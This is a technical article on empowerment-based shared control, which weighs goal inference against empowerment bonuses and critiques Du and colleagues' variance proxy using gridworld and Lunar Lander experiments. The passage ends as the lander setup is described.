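# Empowerment-based shared control in teleoperation and piloting tasks

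## Shared control and the idea of helping without knowing the goal

Empowerment-based shared control is a method for helping a person operate a machine. A learning assistant steers the machine toward states from which the person's own actions can lead to many different outcomes, without first working out which outcome the person wants. The method combines shared control, an older idea from robotics, with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire had proposed empowerment in 2005 for a quite different purpose.

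In teleoperation, a person drives a machine from a distance. At one extreme the machine only copies the operator's movements, and at the other it runs itself. Shared control lies between the two, with a person and an automated assistant jointly determining the machine's actions. *Human-Robot Shared Control for Humanized End-Effector Teleoperation* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Much of the recent literature calls it "shared autonomy", which *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) treats as a new name for the same thing. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses a typical division of labour. Participants steered a robot arm by moving a second arm and were told to attend only to the coarse motion. The software corrected small errors of position and angle,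 and once a part was near its hole, it finished the insertion.

The computer game Lunar Lander is a simple example of shared control. The player has to land a spacecraft between two flags using only six commands, because the main thruster is either on or off and the side thrusters push left, right or not at all. On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the game's difficulty to slow human reactions, sensitive controls and a fast-moving craft. If the lander starts to drift left, for example, the player may press right too late, when the craft has already tilted further, and then hold the key so long that it swings the other way. In the shared-control version, an assistant between the keyboard and the thrusters receives each command along with the craft's position, speed and tilt, and either passes the command on or sends a different one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied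 this version in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they called the player the pilot and the assistant the copilot.

Other systems mix the person's and the machine's commands. Farhadi and colleagues give the common formula, u_final = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_AI, where α runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine has full control). This works for speeds and forces but not for the lander, because the copilot must choose one of six commands at every step, and half of "left" plus half of "right" is not one of them.

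The copilots discussed here learn through reinforcement learning. The program attempts a task many times, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The rule it learns is called its policy. A copilot's policy takes the state of the craft and the pilot's latest commands and returns the command to execute. The designer has to express the copilot's objective through the reward. This is easy if the copilot can see the flags, because the reward can include a bonus for landing between them and a penalty for crashing. If only the pilot can see them, the copilot may learn to fly well but still land in the wrong place.

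### Guessing the goal

The usual approach is goal inference, which means estimating a person's goal from their actions and then helping them reach it. The textbook form requires a list of candidate goals and a model of how a person would act when pursuing each one. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal. After every action, it raises the probability of the goals that make that action likely and lowers the others.

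In an invented example with two landing pads, the copilot's model is that a pilot who wants the left pad presses left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the reverse for the right pad. Starting from even odds, one press of the left key raises the probability that the pilot wants the left pad to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Once this probability is high enough, the copilot starts steering left by itself.

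*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the first paper to try empowerment-based assistance with people, describes two problems with inferring the pilot's goal from a list of candidates. First, the true goal may be missing from the list. If the pilot wants to land on the flat ground between the two pads, the probabilities for the pads must still add up to one, so the copilot will sooner or later favour a place the pilot never meant to go. Second, a longer list makes this less likely, but more candidates then fit the same few key presses, so the copilot takes longer to identify the goal.

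The other problem is that people do not act as the model assumes. A pilot who notices late that they are heading for the left pad too fast will press right several times in a row to brake. Under the model above, three such presses raise the copilot's estimate that the pilot wants the right pad from 50% to 98%. The estimate is wrong because the model does not account for braking.

More sophisticated inference changes these problems but doesn't remove them. Farhadi and colleagues note that probabilistic methods depend heavily on the accuracy of their models and starting probabilities, and that methods trained on recorded behaviour perform poorly on intentions outside their training data. They also note that systems typically take more control when they are more confident in the inferred intent. A confident mistake is therefore worse than an uncertain one, because the person is less able to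 correct it.

Du and colleagues raise another concern, which would remain even if the robot inferred the person's goal perfectly. Suppose a person wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot that knows this could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Both achieve the goal, and goal inference alone gives no reason to prefer clearing the path so that the person can walk.

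### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, were looking for a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot with no particular task. They were not thinking about assistants. Their examples included money, status among chimpanzees, and the board game Othello, where it helps to keep many moves available. They summarized the idea colloquially as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

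In the form that Du and colleagues use, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(actions) of I(actions; end state | s)

The actions form a sequence whose fixed length, the horizon, is the number of steps one looks ahead. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the end state. The formula starts with the uncertainty about the end state before the actions are known, which is large when different actions lead to many different places. It then subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, which is due to chance. A state scores high only if the person can reliably reach many outcomes.

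Without randomness, the second term is zero. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a proof that empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of reachable end states. For example, a person on a square grid can step in any of four directions or stay put. If there are walls on all four sides, all five actions leave the person in the same cell, so empowerment is log2 1 = 0 bits. Without the walls, the same five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits.

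Klyubin and colleagues give the number of reachable cells on the open grid after n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1. A horizon of two steps therefore gives 13 cells (3.70 bits), and a horizon of five steps gives 61 (5.93 bits).

The "max" in the formula matters because mutual information depends on how the actions are chosen. If someone on the open grid always steps left, their end state is entirely predictable, so knowing their action removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. Empowerment uses the best possible way of choosing, which here means picking each of the five actions equally often, so it measures what the person could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that only this potential influence counts. An assistant can therefore compute empowerment without observing how the person behaves. The weakness is that a real pilot with slow hands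 cannot use every option the formula includes, and later work on "effective empowerment" measures the influence of the actions people actually take.

Randomness in the results of actions lowers empowerment. *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, 2013) illustrates this with a pop-up window that has an OK and a Cancel button. If each button always does what its label says, the user has 1 bit of empowerment. If Cancel acts as OK one time in ten, the user has about 0.76 bits. If both buttons produce either result with equal chance, the user has zero bits, even though there are still two buttons to press.

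Measuring empowerment requires deciding beforehand what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment by what the agent can perceive, whereas Du and colleagues used the end state itself. The choice can greatly change the result. When Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push, five-step empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now finish in the same cell with the box in different positions. When the agent could not sense the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. A designer who leaves something out of the state therefore excludes the person's control over it from the measure, perhaps without noticing. A lander's position varies smoothly, so there are no cells to count, and Du and colleagues instead used the variance of a few simulated end positions.

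### Four doors

Du and colleagues open their paper with an example that compares the two approaches. A robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that relies on goal inference wrongly guesses B and opens it, so C stays closed. A robot that relies on empowerment opens both B and C.

Opening all four doors gives the person no more empowerment than opening only B and C, because empowerment depends on how many distinct places the person can reach. Door A is too small for the person to fit through, and door D leads to the same place as C. If only places count, and the person can otherwise only stay where they are, both choices give three outcomes, or log2 3 = 1.58 bits.

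The robot in this scene can help without knowing the person's goals, but it must know the person's abilities and the building's layout, including that the person does not fit through A and where D leads. Empowerment also gives B, where the person does not want to go, the same weight as C. This does no harm when the robot can freely open both doors. If it had time to open only one, empowerment would give it no basis for choosing the right door over the wrong one, and even a mediocre guess about the goal would do better.

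### Before the first users

Researchers extended empowerment from keeping one's own options open to keeping someone else's open some years before anyone tested the idea on people. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game. Earlier companions had mostly modelled the player's goals. This one looked two moves ahead and chose the action that maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's influence on what the player perceives (0.3) and the companion's own empowerment (0.2). A dead player has zero empowerment, so when an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy, even though it had not been given a rule to protect anyone.

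The companion tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, because its calculation treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a correction they describe as trust, which excludes player actions likely to kill the companion. The corrected model therefore relies on an assumption about how the player behaves, even though it includes no goals. Their evidence is the companion's behaviour in a handful of purpose-built scenarios, and they left the experience of human players to future work.

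Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, made this proposal for robots in general. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, but only while the person is close enough to walk through the gap. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person, because the robot is then in the way. Salge and Polani call these scenarios proof of principle and do not claim that the measure is a complete ethics for robots.

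Trendafilov and Murray-Smith had already measured empowerment in an experiment with people. Their 12 participants steered a car along a moving road on a phone screen under three conditions. Empowerment was 1.58 bits with no disturbance, 0.49 bits with random noise, and 0.06 bits with noise and a delay of ten control steps. Participants made fewer errors in the first condition than in the other two, average frustration rose as empowerment fell, and nine of the 12 liked the undisturbed version best. These results fit the idea that people do better when they have more control in this sense, but the support is weak. Noise and delay would make steering harder under any theory, and three conditions are too few to separate the effect of empowerment from that of the number of disturbances. The study also had no assistant that tried to increase empowerment. In 2020, Du and colleagues described their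 work as the first, to their knowledge, to use empowerment successfully with an artificial agent assisting real users.

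## How the copilot's reward measures human control

Du and colleagues made the person's empowerment part of the assistant's reward. At every step of training, the assistant receives

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

R_original covers what the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as a penalty for robot collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state. The empowerment weight, c_emp, sets how much that estimate matters relative to R_original. When c_emp is zero, the copilot is the no-empowerment baseline.

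In Lunar Lander, R_original is broader than this definition suggests, because it includes the reward for landing between the flags. The copilot cannot see the flags, but it receives the pilot's last 20 commands and can learn to infer from them roughly where the pilot is heading. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Du and colleagues' paper called this a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance. That seems right, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that a copilot trained this way will implicitly try to infer the goal. The lander experiments therefore test what an empowerment bonus adds to a copilot that already does some goal inference.

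### Why exact empowerment was too slow

Training on this reward requires computing E_human for every state the craft passes through, while a person is at the keyboard. The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts by weighting all possible action sequences equally. It compares the end states of each sequence with those of the whole weighted mix, gives more weight to the sequences with the most distinctive end states, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

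The method takes a lot of computation because it must list every sequence of commands. With the lander's six commands and a horizon of ten steps, there are 6^10 sequences, or about 60 million, and each further step multiplies the number by six. The method also needs a table of end states. If a designer divides each of the craft's two position coordinates, two speeds, tilt and rate of rotation into only ten bins, the table has a million cells.

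One kind of faster approximation trains a second model to predict from the end state which actions led to it. The more accurate the predictions, the more information the end state carries about the actions, and this gives a lower bound on empowerment. Du and colleagues judged that all the existing methods still required too much computation for a copilot that learns while a person plays. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation* (2020) proposed an estimate that takes less computation, but it was tested on stabilizing simulated systems, with no person to assist. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) still named scaling to high-dimensional settings as the major limitation of earlier work.

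Counting end states, as on a grid, would also fail to distinguish a craft with room to manoeuvre from one whose thrusters barely move it. The lander moves continuously rather than from cell to cell, so nearly every one of the 60 million sequences ends somewhere slightly different, and both craft would get about 26 bits.

### The variance proxy

Du and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of how far apart the end states are. Their Algorithm 1 works like this:

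1. Start from the current state of the machine.
2. Pick T random actions and simulate where they lead.
3. Record the end state, go back to the starting state, and repeat until there are N end states.
4. Put all the recorded numbers in one flat list and return the variance of that list.

This variance proxy replaces E_human in the reward. For the lander, Du and colleagues used ten random sequences per state and recorded the craft's final position after each.

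An example using only height shows what the proxy rewards. Suppose four random sequences take a hovering craft to heights of 7, 9, 11 and 13 metres, which gives a variance of 5. If the craft starts out falling, so that each sequence ends 6 metres lower, the heights are 1, 3, 5 and 7 metres and the variance is still 5. If it falls so fast that each sequence would end 12 metres lower, three of the four hit the ground, the heights are 0, 0, 0 and 1 metres, and the variance drops to 0.19.

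In open air, the starting speed of a craft that stays level shifts every end position by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged, so the proxy does not reward slow flight in itself. Speed lowers the bonus when it brings the craft so close to an obstacle that different commands no longer change the outcome. The copilot's warning time depends on the horizon T. With a very short horizon, a craft heading for a crash scores as well as a safe one until shortly before it hits the ground.

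The estimate from ten sequences is also rough. If the end positions follow a bell curve, the variance of ten samples of one coordinate typically differs from its average by about 47%, so the bonus for the same state can vary considerably between visits. Reinforcement learning can still work with this noise because it averages over many visits, but the noise slows learning.

Choosing the actions at random causes a more serious loss. Exact empowerment uses the best possible mix of action sequences, so it includes options that take a deliberate series of moves. If the only way out of a cave is to press right ten times in a row, a random sequence of ten commands has a one in 60 million chance of finding it. Exact empowerment counts this exit, which a person would find easily, but the proxy almost certainly will not.

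The algorithm also needs a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly. Du and colleagues describe the rules by which the state changes as unknown to the assistant, but calculating the bonus requires running those rules N × T times from every state. A computer game can be reset this way. For a real drone, the designer would need a simulation accurate enough to replace it during training. After training, the copilot follows its learned policy and no longer needs the bonus.

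The reviewer who raised the question of goal inference also asked whether the bonus would teach the copilot to prevent landing. Near the ground, many action sequences end in almost the same place, so the bonus falls just as the pilot is about to succeed. Landing also ends the game, so the copilot stops receiving bonuses. Suppose that staying in the air earns 0.2 per step and landing earns a single reward of 100. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, 1,000 steps in the air earn 200, so the copilot does better by never landing. Copilots with too large an empowerment weight, c_emp, did learn to hover. The lander copilot therefore needs the landing reward as well, and a c_emp small enough not to outweigh it.

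### A check against the pendulum

Du and colleagues compared the variance proxy with true empowerment on a pendulum, a system whose empowerment other researchers had already mapped. Each state is a combination of the pendulum's angle and speed. Both measures are highest at the upright position and comparatively low in states where the pendulum has too little energy to swing over the top.

The upright position scores highest because a slight push decides which way the pendulum falls, so small actions lead to very different end states. A bonus for control can therefore produce stabilization, since a pendulum left alone falls from the top and a program has to keep balancing it to go on collecting the bonus. A person who reacts slowly would find this position very hard to manage because small errors grow quickly. A copilot that reacts at every step can do the balancing while the person decides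 where to go.

The comparison is encouraging but limited. Du and colleagues show the two maps side by side and point to shared features, but they do not measure how closely the maps agree, and they leave a rigorous study of the proxy to future work. A pendulum is also a favourable case, because chance does not disturb its motion much more in some regions than in others, and it has no narrow exits that random actions would miss.

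The first posted version of Du and colleagues' paper has no pendulum comparison. They added it after reviewers objected to the proxy. One reviewer said that the proxy "feels like an engineering solution" and complained that the paper never compared it with the true value of empowerment. Another thought it was a strong claim to call the work an application of empowerment, given how far the proxy is from the definition. A third was dubious because the paper treated the lander results as support for empowerment in general, when the lander experiments tested only the proxy.

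The pendulum results and a later gridworld trial supply the missing comparison between the proxy and the direct estimate. In the gridworld, the proxy succeeded almost as often as the direct estimate but took more steps. The last objection still stands, because nobody has measured how closely the proxy agrees with empowerment on the lander. The lander results are evidence for the proxy, a bonus that rewards widely spread end positions, and they support empowerment only as far as the two agree on that task.

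### When chance causes the spread

Unlike empowerment, variance treats movement caused by chance in the same way as movement caused by the person.

The difference is easy to calculate for a Gaussian channel, a simple model in which the end position is the sum of two bell-shaped quantities, the effect of the person's actions and a random disturbance. Call the variance of the actions' effect the signal and the variance of the disturbance the noise. The most information that such a channel can carry is ½ log2(1 + signal/noise) bits, while the variance of the end positions is signal + noise. Here are four invented states:

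| State | Signal | Noise | Empowerment (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.16 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0.08 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 0.01 | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| D | 5 | 0.1 | 2.84 | 5.1 |

The person's actions account for most of what happens in state A but only a tenth of what happens in state B, where gusty wind might account for the rest. The person has about 15 times as much empowerment in A, but B earns twice the bonus, so a copilot trained with the proxy would steer from A toward B.

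A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave an everyday example of this problem. Someone who uses a pedestrian crossing almost certainly reaches the other side, whereas jaywalking can end in many different ways. The reviewer asked what a wheelchair would do if it used the proxy to try to empower its occupant. If traffic adds enough variety to the outcomes, the wheelchair will favour jaywalking. Exact empowerment would subtract that variety because the occupant did not choose it.

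Du and colleagues state in their revised paper that the proxy assumes "homogeneous noise and high SNR". Homogeneous noise means that chance disturbs the machine equally in every state, and a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means that the actions matter much more than the disturbances. The decision to accept the paper lists this assumption among the paper's clear limitations.

In the Gaussian model, the assumption of equal noise matters more than the assumption of a strong signal. Empowerment can be written as ½ log2(variance/noise), so if the noise is the same everywhere, a state with more variance always has more empowerment, even when the signal is weak. A strong signal alone does not guarantee this. In states C and D, the signal is 400 and 50 times the noise, respectively. C has about 1.5 bits more empowerment, yet D earns the larger bonus. The main concern for a designer using the proxy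 is therefore whether some places are much more unpredictable than others.

Even with equal noise, a copilot trained on variance can behave differently from one trained on empowerment. With a noise of 1, raising the signal from 4 (state A) to 16 raises empowerment from 1.16 to 2.04 bits and variance from 5 to 17. Three steps in state A give a total of 3.48 bits and a total variance of 15. One step at the stronger signal, followed by two steps in which the person has no control, gives only 2.04 bits but a total variance of 19. A copilot trained on variance would therefore accept two steps without human control to get one step with a wider choice.

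Differences in noise between states probably did little harm in the lander experiments, because the game's simulator adds little randomness of its own. They would matter much more for a drone that can fly either in a sheltered yard or in gusts above the rooftops.

### What happens when the coordinates go into one list

The last line of Algorithm 1 returns Var(flatten(S_f)), where S_f is the list of end states. Flattening turns a list of positions such as (x1, y1), (x2, y2) into a single list x1, y1, x2, y2. The variance of that list is

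(Vx + Vy)/2 + ((mean x − mean y)/2)²

where Vx and Vy are the variances of the two coordinates. The first term is the spread that the proxy should measure. The second depends only on where the end positions lie on average. Du and colleagues do not discuss it. It follows from arithmetic on the algorithm as printed and is not one of their findings.

If every random sequence ends at the same point, (0, 1), the person has no influence, yet the flat list is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a variance of 0.25. If the end positions instead varied around that point with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the spread would add only 0.01. The location would then contribute 25 times as much to the bonus as the person's control.

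This extra term also varies across the screen. If all sequences end at (−1, 1), the term is 1, and if they all end at (1, 1), it is zero. A copilot would receive more reward for keeping the craft in the upper left than in the upper right, although the pilot has no control in either place. Moving the coordinate origin would change which side received more reward, even with the craft unchanged.

For a craft directly above a landing pad at (0, 0), the extra term grows with height. It would reward the copilot for staying up and descending slowly, even where slowing down gave the pilot no wider choice of end positions. A bonus that actually measured control might also produce hovering and gentle descent, so an observer could not tell from the craft's behavior which part of the bonus was responsible.

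It is unclear whether this affected the experiments. The text on the lander mentions only the variance in the craft's final positions, which could also mean a separate variance for each coordinate. Du and colleagues released their code, but its introductory file does not describe how the bonus is calculated. The lander source code, which has its own directory, would show the calculation and is worth checking before reusing the printed formula.

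Calculating the variance of each coordinate separately and adding the results would remove the false bonus, but the total still wouldn't determine empowerment. If a craft has a noise variance of 1 in each direction and a signal variance of 8 sideways but none vertically, its total variance is 10 and its pilot has 1.58 bits of empowerment. A craft with the same noise and a signal variance of 4 in each direction has the same total variance but gives its pilot 2.32 bits, because the pilot can make two independent choices.

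The proxy also depends on the units. Measuring the craft's position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance by 10,000 but leaves empowerment in bits unchanged. A c_emp value that works for one machine therefore has no particular meaning for another, or for the same machine in different units. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked for details of how the choice of state variables affects the proxy. The units and the flattening both show that the effect can be large.

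### A controllable machine and an obeyed pilot

The random actions in Algorithm 1 go straight to the machine. For the lander, the bonus measures how widely the thrusters can scatter the craft from its current position. It does not measure whether the copilot passes on the pilot's commands.

Suppose two copilots keep the lander upright in the same spot, but one lets the pilot steer whenever this is safe and the other ignores the keyboard completely. Both receive the same bonus because the craft is in the same state and the thrusters work equally well, even though the second copilot's pilot has zero bits of influence over where the craft goes. Du and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty in one sentence, saying that the shared system's empowerment is "coupled" because the person and the copilot control the same lander.

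The landing reward also encourages the copilot to follow the pilot's commands, since they are its only source of information about the flags. So does a rule from the earlier copilot by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, on which Du and colleagues built. That copilot estimates the total future reward that would follow each command, and passes on the pilot's command unless the estimate for that command is more than a set margin below the best one. The rule directly limits when the copilot can override the pilot, but adding a bonus changes the estimates the rule uses. A command that would take the craft to a state with a lower bonus gets a lower estimate, and if c_emp is large enough, the copilot will override that command even when the pilot has a good reason for it.

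Du and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract than the lander bonus can support. In one version they say that the objective "preserves" the person's autonomy, and in the conference proceedings they say that it "increases" it. On their project page, they explain that the copilot slows the craft down in one clip "to increase human control". A slower craft may well be easier for a person to fly. But the bonus does not measure reaction times or what the person can get the craft to do, so only an experiment with people could show whether they gain control.

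To measure the pilot's own influence, the simulated futures would have to pass random key presses through the copilot's current policy to the thrusters. A copilot that ignored the keyboard would then produce the same end position every time and receive no bonus for spread in end positions. The calculation would be harder because the bonus would change whenever the copilot's policy changed. The simulated pilot would also still lack a real person's habits and delays.

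The problem does not arise in the same way when the person and the assistant act separately. In the four-door example, the robot opens doors and the person walks. The robot can block the person's way, which lowers the quantity that the reward measures, but it cannot replace the person's step to the left with a step to the right.

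## Moving blocks for a trapped person: the gridworld test

In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person walks across a grid toward a goal cell, and an assistant moves blocks that are too heavy for the person. Neither can control the other's movements, so the assistant helps in a shared workspace rather than sharing control of one machine. The grid is small enough to estimate empowerment by counting end states, which allowed a direct comparison with goal inference.

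The person moves greedily, always stepping closer to the goal. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move a block into any adjacent open cell. In one layout, the person starts in the centre of the grid with a block on each side. In the other, they start in a corner, shut in by two blocks. Du and colleagues highlighted these layouts because the centre of a grid has the highest empowerment and a corner the lowest, and because a trapped person needs help most. They ran 100 trials per assistant, with random goals. A trial failed if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

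### What the assistants calculated

To estimate empowerment, the assistant sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final states of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. It assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell, but made no assumption about where they wanted to go.

An invented example with a two-step horizon shows how this frees a trapped person. With blocks on all four sides, the person can only finish where they started, which gives 0 bits. If the assistant pushes the right-hand block one cell outward, the person can also finish in the gap or in the cells just above and below it. That makes four end states, or 2 bits. Pushing the left-hand block outward as well gives seven (2.81 bits), and pushing out all four gives nine (3.17 bits). The assistant therefore has a reason to keep opening sides until the person can leave in every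 direction.

The count is the same whichever side the assistant opens first, so it may start with the wrong one. If the goal lies straight to the left and the assistant opens the sides in random order, it takes an average of 2.5 moves to open the left side. An assistant that knows the goal opens that side first.

The published description does not make clear whether the sampled trajectories include the assistant's moves. If only the person acts, the blocks stay in place, because the person cannot move them, and the count measures the person's options. If the assistant also acts, different block positions raise the count even when the person is stuck. With open space around the four blocks, a single move by the assistant can produce any of 12 arrangements, so a person who cannot move at all would score 3.58 bits. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper also found it unclear what part reinforcement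 learning played in this experiment.

Du and colleagues tested the goal-inference assistant with three kinds of candidate goal lists: two cells including the true goal, two cells without it, and every cell. They also tested an oracle, an assistant that knows the goal, to show the best result one could expect.

### Success rates and step counts

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
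|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

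Du and colleagues report the long-list result twice, once for a known goal and once for an unknown goal, with identical figures. The long list contains every cell, so it always includes the goal, and the table above therefore shows the result in a single row.

Goal inference with a short, correct list of goals did best, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Empowerment also succeeded every time, but it took 87% more steps than goal inference in the centre and 20% more in the corner. The variance proxy took 40% more steps than the direct count in the centre and 68% more in the corner. It failed once in 200 trials, which Du and colleagues attribute to its inaccuracy, because it occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

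Du and colleagues removed failed trials before averaging the step counts for goal inference, so the averages can be misleading. In the centre, the long list appears faster than the correct short list (2.27 steps against 2.57), but half of the simulated people never arrived with the long list. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the long list's average would be about 501.

The limit of 1,000 steps is arbitrary, but empowerment has a better average than the long list as long as a failure counts as more than about 7 steps in the centre layout, or 13 in the corner. The comparison with a short list depends on how often that list includes the true goal. In the centre layout, if a failure counts as 1,000 steps, the short list must include the true goal about 99.5% of the time for goal inference to be faster on average. If someone can rescue the person after 20 steps, 73% is enough.

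With 100 trials per condition, the large differences in the centre are well beyond chance. Empowerment probably also succeeded more often in the corner, with 100 successes in 100 trials against 92 in 100 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.007). The size of that advantage is uncertain. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates, 96.4% to 100% and 84.8% to 96.5%, just touch. The trials are too few to show whether a wrong list is worse than a long one, since 55% against 50% and 92% against 90% could easily be chance.

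These intervals account only for the random choice of goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reused this task in harder versions with 5 to 10 blocks and illustrates it on a five-by-five grid. If the original grid was the same size, there were only 24 possible goals besides the starting cell, and 100 random draws would have picked each about four times. Testing more layouts would therefore be more informative than running more trials. Du and colleagues report on their project page that empowerment achieved 100% success across a variety of starting arrangements, but the table in the paper covers only these two.

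### How the person and the assistant get stuck

Nearly all the difference in success comes from one kind of failure, in which the goal-inference assistant puts a block on the true goal. Here is an invented case in the centre layout:

1. The person wants the cell two places to their right. The assistant's list contains only the two right-hand corners of the grid.
2. The assistant opens the right side by pushing that block one cell outward, onto the true goal. Both corners are still reachable, so by its own calculation this costs nothing.
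3. The person steps into the gap. The step brings them equally close to both corners, so the probabilities stay at 50% each.
4. The person is now next to the goal. Every free neighbouring cell is farther away, so a greedy person waits.
5. The assistant receives no new evidence about the goal, and both corners already have a clear path. It has no reason to touch the block, and nothing changes until the trial ends at step 1,000.

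A long list of candidate goals includes the true goal, but the assistant can still assign that goal too little probability to keep blocks off it. Failures were much more common in the centre layout, possibly because four blocks could land on the goal there, compared with only two in the corner layout.

An assistant that counts the person's possible end states has a reason to move the block in step 5. With a horizon of one step and no other obstacles nearby, a person beside one block can end up in any of four cells (2 bits). Moving the block away raises the number to five (2.32 bits).

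Du and colleagues explain the result by saying that blocking the person would reduce the person's empowerment. That holds for a short horizon but not necessarily for a long one. On a five-by-five grid with four blocks, a person with enough time can reach all 21 free cells if the blocks do not cut any off. The score is then 4.39 bits whether a block covers the goal or some other cell, so the assistant gains nothing by moving a block off the goal. Du and colleagues do not give the horizon in their account of the experiment. Their perfect success rate is consistent with a short horizon, but also with an assistant that moves blocks at random when the scores tie.

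### Would a better baseline escape?

The deadlock lasts only if the assistant learns nothing from the person's waiting. Stopping beside a block is strong evidence that the person's goal is under it, because someone who wanted a corner and had a clear path to it would keep walking.

Suppose the assistant has a long list of possible goals and gives the blocked cell only a 1% probability of being the person's goal. It assumes that a person waits 90% of the time when a block covers their goal and 2% of the time when the way is clear. This probability rises to 31% after one wait and 95% after two, and the assistant would then move the block.

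This doesn't work when the true goal is missing from the list. The person is equally unlikely to wait whichever corner is the goal, so waiting leaves both corners at 50%. The assistant needs another candidate, "none of these". If that candidate starts at 1% and predicts a 20% chance of waiting at each step, its probability reaches 50% after two waits and 91% after three. This would indicate that the list was wrong, but not where the goal was. A simple rule would be enough to finish the task, such as moving any block that the person has stood still beside for three steps.

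It is hard to say how far the tested baseline was from this, because Du and colleagues' paper does not specify the baseline's update rule. A reviewer quoted the sentence describing the baseline and asked, "How exactly does the baseline method do this?" The final version has the same sentence and no formula. The released code should contain the rule, and anyone relying on the comparison ought to check whether the rule treats waiting as an action.

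Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would resolve these failures, since a person standing next to a covered goal gains options when the block moves, and they suggest hybrid methods as future work. If such a switch turned every failure of the long-list assistant into a success at step 10, that assistant would average 6.1 steps in the centre and 4.9 in the corner, compared with 4.8 and 5.24 for empowerment. Both methods would then succeed every time, and which was faster would depend on the layout. The experiment is therefore good evidence that goal inference can fail badly when the assistant has no way to detect that it is wrong, but much weaker evidence that an assistant should avoid inferring goals.

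The simulated person also makes the deadlock worse than it might be with a real person. A real person stuck beside a block would probably point at it, or walk around it and come back, and the assistant could learn from either.

### What the layouts favour

Du and colleagues did not test an assistant that moves blocks at random. Such an assistant would be slow, but it would never get stuck in a deadlock, and it would probably free nearly everyone within 1,000 steps. The 100% success rate is therefore an easy standard for empowerment to meet, and the step counts better measure how well it helps. But without a random assistant for comparison, readers can't tell how much of an improvement 4.8 steps is.

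The task also suits empowerment because no cell in the gridworld is dangerous and the person never has to give up options to get what they want, as they would if the goal were at the end of a narrow tunnel. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper noted that in both of its test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal, and asked for a harder test with hazards or obstacles. The decision to accept the paper also lists its "simplistic domains" as a limitation. The person is alone on the grid, so a block moved out of their way cannot end up in someone else's, a problem later studied in gridworlds with a second person.

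The goals were random too, which suits a measure that gives every reachable cell the same weight. In a real building, most people head for a few doors, and an assistant that knew which ones would have an advantage. In this experiment, only the assistant with the short, correct list of goals had that advantage.

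## The lunar-lander copilot with simulated pilots

After the gridworld, Du and colleagues tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, first with simulated pilots and then with people.

The standard *Lunar Lander* game has four commands (nothing, left engine, main engine, right engine) and a landing pad that is always at the same coordinates, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. An autopilot can learn this version without a pilot's help. Du and colleagues used a version from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which the pad is at a random horizontal position each game and only the pilot knows where. The main engine and a side thruster can also fire together in this version, which makes six commands.

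The copilot receives eight numbers at every step: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical speed, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. A game lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second. It ends sooner if the lander crashes, flies off the screen or comes to rest on the ground.

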